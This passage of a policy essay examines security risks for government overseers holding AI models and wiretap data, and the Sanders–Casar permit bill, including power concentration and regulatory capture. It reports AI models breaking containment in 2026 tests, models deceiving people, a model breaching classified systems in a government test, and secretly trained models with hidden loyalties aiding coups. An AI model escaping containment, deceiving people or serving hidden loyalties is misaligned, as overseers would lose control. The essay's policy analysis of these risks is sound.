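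CALEA probably contributed mainly by giving the hackers more to steal. From a list of tapped numbers, Chinese intelligence could learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. It is unclear how many court orders the hackers saw, whether they warned anyone, and whether they used the interception functions to listen to calls. Phone companies carried out wiretaps before CALEA passed in 1994 and would have kept some records of them without it, so only part of this loss is a second-order effect of the Act.

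### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA already required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The commission said companies were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

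Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. The privacy organisation EPIC (2025) and staff from two other groups defended it. In November the commission, now under new leadership, rescinded the ruling and dropped the proposed rules. It explained why in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (FCC, 2025).

The legal objection has some force, since the relevant section of CALEA covers interception inside a company's "switching premises" and the January ruling applied it to entire networks. The FCC also argued that it could not enforce the duty without first adopting rules through public consultation, but it had been preparing such a consultation and cancelled it.

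The FCC's practical argument, that the January ruling did not respond to the nature of the threat, is weaker. By the FCC's own account, the hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and the ruling had told companies to repair known flaws. The FCC preferred the companies' voluntary promises to repair equipment faster, tighten access and share information about attacks. These may well help, but Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, objected that Salt Typhoon had shown "just how few incentives exist" for companies to fix such problems. The law still requires phone companies to build wiretap access, but much of the protection around it is voluntary.

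### Breaches at the agencies themselves

Police also hold wiretap records, which gives intruders a second place to steal them. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on one of its systems. The system was unclassified and held phone surveillance records and personal details of people under investigation, according to the Associated Press (2026). The intruders used a commercial internet provider's infrastructure to get past the bureau's security. In March the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). In its notice to Congress, the department did not name a culprit or describe what the intruders might have taken.

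A much larger theft came to light in 2015 at the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency. It kept the forms that people fill in for a security clearance, which ask about debts, drug use, mental health, relatives and foreign contacts. The agency announced that hackers had taken background records on 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million spouses and others who had not applied for a clearance. A related theft took 4.2 million personnel files. Many people were in both sets, so the two thefts affected about 22.1 million people in total. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

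Storing the forms in one place made such a large theft possible, but spreading them across many agencies might have left some on even weaker systems. It is easier to criticise how long the agency kept them accessible. The agency said that anyone it had investigated since 2000 was probably affected. If an agency adds a million files a year and keeps 15 years of them on a connected system, one break-in can expose 15 million files. Moving files to offline storage after two years would reduce that to 2 million.

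### "Keys Under Doormats" and the police's reply

Officials in the United States, Britain and elsewhere wanted police with proper authorisation to be able to read encrypted data, which would require companies to keep a way of unlocking it. A month after the US government disclosed the personnel breach, 15 computer security experts argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) that this would make everyone's data less secure.

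Their first objection was that a company that might have to unlock old messages for the police cannot delete every key. Modern services can limit the damage from a stolen key by using a new one for each conversation and then deleting it. The second was that access would add complexity, since each new function can interact with others in ways engineers do not foresee. According to the paper, the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch it tested that had been built to comply with CALEA. The third was that whoever held the keys would become a very attractive target, as the personnel agency had been. The experts also asked which governments would get access, since a company that unlocked messages for the US government would find it hard to refuse the Chinese government.

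Law enforcement officials reply that they need access, with due authorisation, to help them solve crimes (Conner-Simons, 2015). A judge may approve a search of a murder suspect's phone, but the order achieves little if nobody can read what is on it. The loss is real, though its size is disputed. The FBI told Congress that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The correct figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Neumann et al., in a shorter version of *Keys Under Doormats*, recall that police also predicted a loss of access in the 1990s but went on to obtain far more data than before.

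The paper makes a strong case against one rule for unlocking all encrypted services, but it does not show that every kind of lawful access is a mistake, since a wiretap on an unencrypted call requires no master key. Salt Typhoon led some officials to emphasise the value of encryption. In December 2024, CISA's Jeff Greene advised Americans to use encrypted messaging because the hackers were still inside some phone networks.

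### What an AI overseer needs to hold

A developer can give AI testers a separate version of a model without filters and leave the public version unchanged, whereas a wiretap function has to cover the whole phone network because police cannot predict whose calls they will need. A compulsory shutdown function would be more like a wiretap. If every copy of a model had to obey a stop command from a government office, an intruder there could disable the model in hospitals across the country. Officials could avoid this risk by ordering the developer's staff to shut the model down, much as CALEA relies on a phone company's employee to activate a wiretap.

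The table sets out what a testing agency might hold and whether it needs a central copy.

| What the agency might hold | What it is for | What a thief could do with it | Need for a central copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to a model on the developer's computers | Most tests of what the model can do | Use the model until the developer notices | None |
| The model's weights | Retraining the model or studying its internal workings | Keep and alter the model permanently | Low, if testers can work at the developer's site |
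| Test questions and results | Comparing models over time | Train a model to pass, or learn which attacks work | Moderate |
| Unpublished findings on dangerous abilities | Getting the developer to fix them | Exploit the weakness before the repair | Low once the developer has fixed it |

A login is the safest of these, but outsiders can still misuse it. In April 2026, members of a private online group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that they relied on a person who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for an outside company, and on details from a data leak at another start-up. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple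 websites. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had got beyond the contractor's systems, and neither article mentions stolen weights. The contractor was private, so this was not a breach of a government overseer, but it shows that outsiders can get in through a tester's account.

Under the American AI Security Act, the risk would depend heavily on whether the NSA received a login or a copy of the weights. Some tests need the weights, such as those that check whether a thief could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. NSA staff could run these tests on the developer's premises, but the developer could then watch them and might learn secret test methods.

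An agency that discovers a working attack has to keep it secret until the developer can stop it, but secrecy also leaves potential victims uninformed. CISA withheld its 2022 report on phone networks for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published the report at once, Congress could have required better security in time to prevent Salt Typhoon's attacks. His claim is speculative, but CISA could at least have published a version without the technical details.

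### Whether a government store would be safer

An agency that holds a model's weights creates an additional copy to steal, because the developer still needs its own to serve customers. Developers are already targets, and a government facility may be better defended than a start-up's, but the additional copy can still raise the overall risk. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and an independent 1 per cent chance of stealing them from the agency. The chance of at least one theft rises from 5 per cent to 5.95 per cent. The agency could cancel out the increase by helping to cut the developer's own risk to about 4 per cent, for example by sharing intelligence about attackers.

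There is also some doubt about how well the government defends its own systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that an Anthropic model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. A US official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA would not comment. The model found these flaws in a government test, which may have given it a better starting position than a foreign hacker would have, and officials can fix them. Even so, a classified network may not be a safe place for a model that is good at breaking into networks.

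Some security rules already apply to overseers. A 2014 law requires American federal agencies and their contractors to protect their computer systems, though hackers still got into the FBI's. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule would have made the personnel breach smaller, but "adequate" leaves a lot to the authorities' judgement. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a more detailed scale, with five levels of security for model weights. The scale is meant for developers, but a government could require any agency that holds weights to meet at least the developer's level.

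Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has made the changes it promised after its July accident, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, though more security work remained. The changes so far mainly guard against a model that acts outside its task. Stopping a thief or a dishonest employee also requires limits on who can use each model and records of what they do with it, which Vodafone lacked in Greece.

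Governments may also disagree about who should have access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. A US official explained that "they're American companies" and did not cite any weakness in the institute's security. Limiting the number of testers leaves fewer accounts for attackers to steal, but British testers might find a danger that the Americans miss. The developers could reduce the risk of theft and keep that second opinion by letting the British team test the models under supervision on the developers' own computers.

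## Proposals to require government permission to train advanced AI

Testing a model on its developer's own computers makes theft less likely, but it happens only after the model has been trained. Some members of Congress want developers to need the government's permission before training starts. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who had questioned Anthropic about its testing accidents, proposed a department that would issue permits to train and release advanced AI. Opponents fear that such permits would give too much power to too few people.

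### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House version, wants her party to take up the bill's main measures on the first day of the new Congress. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the bill is gaining support but leaves open whether moderate Democrats will back it.

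The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that outperforms people in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models match people at many tasks, so an official could have read that wording as a ban on products already on sale.

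The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has already seen models try to deceive real people. Officials could ban many current models or almost none, depending on how strictly they read this part of the bill.

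A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists, would enforce the bans. Its powers would cover "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU AI Act. The department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. Fairly small companies could afford a training run of this size. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, renting the chips for one run would cost about $14 million.

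Work on advanced systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The Standard reports that during this pause developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems, or deploy any that they had not yet released. Developers use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, to correct bad behaviour. Without an exception for repairs, a developer that discovered dangerous behaviour in a model already on sale could not fine-tune the model to remove it. This loss of protection would be a second-order risk, and it would grow with every month the department took to hire its staff.

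After the pause, a developer would submit its plans before starting work. It would need one authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model and another to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Wilkins says the secretary would have full access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

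Company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other people could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose the assets and intellectual property involved, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and stop doing business for good. These penalties would discourage secret training, but they would also discourage companies from disputing the department's reading of a vague rule, since being wrong could end the company.

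### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders and Casar argue that developers are losing control of their products, citing the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models during tests. Sanders said that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. He told reporters on a call that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

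His office also points out that large developers have said they would pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word. Casar said no other industry sets its own safety limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. He particularly wants to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. He stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

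Both men also want the United States to pursue a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump opposes any pause. The day before the sponsors presented their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in.

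Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

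The 2026 accidents support only part of this case. Several companies failed to contain their models during tests, but better isolation could have prevented most of the damage without stopping any training. The argument for a pause depends more on a forecast that later models will be much harder to contain, which the accidents make more believable but do not prove. The complaint about voluntary promises is easier to support, because nobody can enforce them.

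The sponsors also object to the power of a few executives. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls them "AI oligarchs". Opponents of permits similarly fear the power of the officials who would issue them.

### Whether permits would concentrate power

One argument against requiring permits is that they would reduce the number of developers, giving more power to those that remain and to the authority that chooses them. Advanced AI would then replace many of the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. A government or company that no longer depended on these people could ignore the courts, voters and regulators who would otherwise correct it.

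In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues argued that industry self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments might need to license the most dangerous kinds of AI development. They conceded that governments could abuse such powers and that companies could capture the regulator. They recommended licensing only where the possible harm was severe and weaker measures looked inadequate.

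Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would create the danger it was meant to prevent. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, he argued, whoever has full access to the models will dominate everyone who has only a restricted version. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and give many people access, so that society could defend itself. His remedy works best for dangers like software flaws, which defenders can repair with the same tools attackers use to find them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

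#### Fewer developers

Permits would probably reduce the number of developers, because applying costs a small company almost as much as a large one. If an application cost 20 million dollars, it would add 2 per cent to a training budget of 1 billion dollars, but it would more than double the cost of training for a company that had planned to spend 14 million on renting chips.

Europe's data protection rules offer some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. Just after the rules took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, which raised concentration among suppliers by about 17 per cent. The rules did not require a permit,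 so a permit system for AI might have a larger effect.

The effect would be smaller for the most advanced models, because the price of chips already keeps most companies from training them. A permit system also need not limit the number of permits. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, licenses medicines from hundreds of companies. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the effect would depend largely on whether the secretary's yearly adjustments to the threshold kept up with falling computing costs.

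#### More power for the survivors and the department

Having fewer models creates a technical weakness as well as a political one. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares this to the 2000s, when most computers ran Microsoft Windows and a single worm could infect huge numbers of them. If most hospitals and banks relied on two permitted models, a flaw in either could cause failures across much of the country. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build AI, because restrictions discourage competition.

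The department's power would come largely from its discretion. The June order on Anthropic's models showed that an official with broad power to forbid can put heavy pressure on a single company. Under this bill, one secretary could refuse permits, raise or lower the threshold and inspect any data centre. The president would effectively hold these powers too, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. If the bill became law in 2027, a Trump appointee would set up the department, and Trump's enthusiasm for superintelligence worries the bill's sponsors. Congress could instead create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, though recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened such officials' protection against dismissal.

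However, power is also concentrating without permits. A handful of companies already build most of the strongest models. If one of them got far ahead, its chief executive could gain enormous influence, and no public official would have the right to inspect the company. An authority with that right divides power as long as it stays independent of the company. The danger is greatest if the two become allies, for example if the company gives the government exclusive tools and the government keeps out its rivals in return.

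#### Replacing the people rulers depend on

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the next step. People trying to seize power illegally have always needed help from many others, any of whom can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI systems that could fight, spy, write software and run offices would remove the need for human help.

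The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could order AI systems that obey only him. An engineer could secretly train a model to serve one person, and it could keep doing so after thousands of organisations had adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to a model much better than anyone else's at hacking or military planning. A permit system is most directly relevant to the last of these, because the authority could create sole access by refusing other applicants.

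People can refuse to carry out orders, but this is an imperfect safeguard. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, and the government used other commanders. It is also unclear how soon AI could replace enough people to weaken this safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI for important work because institutions change slowly, which would leave time to notice and resist. Current systems cannot run an army, though they can already do some of the hacking and surveillance that a plot would need.

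This part of the argument is therefore a forecast, but it is hard for the sponsors to dismiss because their own definition of superintelligence includes AI that could overthrow the federal government. They can answer that their bill bans such AI outright, but that answer works only if the ban also binds the government. The press release says that no "person or entity" may develop superintelligence. American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so the law should name the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

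#### Escaping correction

An ordinary agency is fairly easy to correct. Judges can overturn its decisions, Congress can cut its budget or rewrite its powers, and voters can replace the president who appointed its head. These checks are slow, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June, but they usually work because officials and police officers comply with the outcome. They would stop working if the government could enforce its decisions without those people, and by then it would be too late to add new checks.

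Permits can help here because they can impose duties on developers. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several institutions. A permit could require all three, whereas a government without legal authority over developers could only request them. Congress could also make the department's powers expire after five years unless Congress renewed them, and give developers a quick hearing before a judge.

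Here too, permits should be judged by how much they change the risk. Suppose that without permits, there is a 2 per cent chance that a company or government uses AI to seize lasting power within 20 years. A badly designed permit system might raise that to 3 per cent, and one with strong duties might lower it to 1.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but they illustrate why the argument is better suited to choosing between permit systems than to rejecting all of them.

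### A single state-backed project

Sole access would be most likely if the government ran the country's only advanced AI project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project that would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a similar project that June in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that start-ups could not keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies and that the American constitution offered better checks than a company's board.

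The Sanders and Casar bill does not propose such a project. A permit system could still lead to one if a department granted a permit to only one developer, or if government security requirements became so strict that only one developer could meet them.

Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson and Hadshar work, examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western developers would stop them from racing one another, but it might alarm China and speed up the international race. The effect on security is also hard to predict. A single project would have fewer sites to defend and probably more help from the intelligence services, but it would attract more determined spies. Forethought was more confident that the merger would concentrate power, because competing companies limit each other and can alert the public to each other's abuses. Mostly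 for that reason, it tentatively opposed a single project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises another objection. A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might sabotage the rival's AI project or attack its data centres, and one huge public project would be an obvious target.

The Manhattan Project also shows how little oversight a secret programme may receive. It employed more than 100,000 people, but only a few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. Harry Truman learned the details in April 1945, after he had become president. Congress took control of the technology the next year by creating the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It could do so because the bomb had not replaced any of the people who make a government obey the law. Supporters of a single AI project cannot assume that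 Congress could also take control of a technology that does much of the work of officials or soldiers.

### Regulatory capture

Even without any threat of a coup, companies might use permits to their own advantage. In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give companies things they cannot get by themselves, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. In return, companies provide politicians with votes and money.

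Consumers usually outnumber companies, but they have less reason to organise. Suppose a rule would transfer 1 billion dollars from 100 million users to five developers. Each developer would gain 200 million dollars and could easily afford lobbyists, while each user would lose 10 dollars, too little to justify spending an afternoon reading the rule.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. States where farmers owned many lorries tended to allow heavier ones, as did states where railway journeys were too long for lorries to compete with trains. Both patterns suggested that organised interests had shaped the limits. He also noted that the federal airline regulator, set up in 1938, had never allowed a new company to start a major national network.

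Airline deregulation later became a problem for the theory. In 1978 Congress removed most controls on fares and routes, although most of the large airlines had wanted to keep them. Capture can therefore end, and showing that an industry benefits from a rule does not prove capture.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) sets a stricter standard for proving capture. A researcher must identify the policy that would have served the public, show that the actual policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry tried to bring about the change and could plausibly have done so. Under this standard, an official's sincere agreement with a company does not by itself prove capture.

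Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes a rule worse but still worth having. They add that industries often want less regulation rather than barriers to competitors, and they call it "corrosive" capture when an industry succeeds in getting it. A department that issued permits only to friendly incumbents would fit Stigler's theory, while one that approved everything within a day would be an example of corrosive capture.

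In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy how the industry influences government. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, came up most often, in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. The interviews show what informed people fear and how it might happen, but they do not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard because they do not trace a particular rule to a particular company's efforts.

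A permit authority would be especially open to influence by the people who supply its information. Only a few thousand people may know how to build or test the strongest models, and most of them work for developers or hope to. The secretary would have to ask these people where to set next year's threshold. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for researchers, and more openness about contacts between officials and companies. The Sanders and Casar bill's scientific board could supply some of that expertise, provided its members did not own shares in the companies they advised on.

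### What developers' lobbying shows

Some critics of licensing think that large developers support it to keep out rivals. They had good reason to think so in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. But the following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

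California's 2024 bill SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove corrosive capture. It would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The veto is consistent with corrosive capture, because the companies clearly tried to stop the bill and got the outcome they wanted. But several Democratic members of Congress and some prominent academics also opposed it, and people still disagree about whether it would have served the public. A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which some developers accepted.

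Developers also spend money on opposite sides of the debate over AI rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards. Anthropic might sincerely want safer AI, or expect the rules to burden its rivals more, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the donation.

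No large developer has publicly asked for the Sanders and Casar bill, and its supporters from the industry are individual employees. That counts against the idea that incumbents designed the measure to protect themselves, but companies that oppose a permit today may defend it once they hold one, as the airlines did. Stigler's theory would have better support if an incumbent lobbied the department for costly requirements that it already met, or for a threshold just low enough to catch a smaller competitor.

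### Whether a pause leads to a faster jump

Another objection is that the bill's pause would create what researchers call a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity, because chip factories would keep working while training stopped. When the pause ended, developers could immediately use the accumulated hardware to train much larger models, and society would face several years of progress within months. Nora Belrose made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Altman made a version of it in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), where he gave a smaller overhang as a reason to prefer that AGI come sooner.

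The size of the jump depends mostly on what happens to investment in chips. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown roughly four- or fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. The table shows the computing power used to train the largest model in existence, as a multiple of the figure for today's largest, and assumes fourfold annual growth if there is no pause. In the rows with a pause, developers resume training after two years.

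| | After 1 year | After 2 years, as the pause ends | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Pause, hardware still grows fourfold a year | 1 | 16 | 64 |
| Pause, hardware grows by half each year | 1 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Pause, no new hardware | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If a two-year pause left investment unchanged, developers would then make a sixteenfold jump in one step. They would end up no further ahead than they would have been without the pause, so the objection is only to how sudden the change would be. A sudden jump could be worse because testers would get no practice on the models in between. It could be less bad than it looks if researchers had used the pause to improve their tests and safeguards.

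Investment in chips would probably slow under a training ban with no known end date, because companies buy many of their chips to train better models. Some growth would continue, since companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers. But a developer that wanted to use those chips for a huge training run would have to take them away from paying users. Fourfold growth is also a generous assumption for the hardware itself, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was growing only about 2.3-fold a year.

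The jump also depends on the pause ending all at once. After the pause, the department could raise the permitted amount of computing fourfold each year, which would spread a sixteenfold increase over two years. An overhang is more dangerous if the pause collapses, for example because a new president abolishes the department overnight or a foreign developer ignores it.

Sanders introduced a bill in March that would limit the hardware itself. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would halt new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. Together with a pause on training, it could produce something close to the last row of the table. But a law creating the new department might meet the condition for ending the halt, and construction could then resume just as the pause on training began. The bill would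 also delay data centres that hospitals and other businesses need for ordinary computing.

Restricting hardware would not stop researchers from finding better methods. They could keep experimenting on models below 10^25 operations, then apply what they had learned to larger ones after the pause. If methods became twice as efficient each year, training would be four times as efficient after a two-year pause, even with no new chips. Some of those improvements might make smaller models dangerous during the pause. Compute thresholds already have this problem, because better methods can substitute for compute.

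The release of GPT-4 gives some idea of how quickly developers can use spare capacity. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that large companies could already afford projects a hundred times bigger and might start them within months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released almost three years later in March 2023, used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-3. Companies had to buy chips, connect them and learn to keep such large training runs from failing. The comparison is loose because no law had held companies back before 2020, but it suggests that a sixteenfold jump could take a year or more rather than weeks.

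The short pauses by companies in 2026, such as Anthropic's halt of several weeks to some of its riskier training, cannot settle whether the overhang argument is right. At fourfold growth a year, six weeks of progress is an increase of about 17 per cent, too little to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. Anthropic could also use its chips for other work during the halt, and not all of its competitors stopped with it. The episode does show that a developer can halt part of its training, change its safeguards and start again without waiting for a government to set up a department. Testing the overhang argument would require a pause of a year or more by most large developers, and records of how many chips they bought during it.
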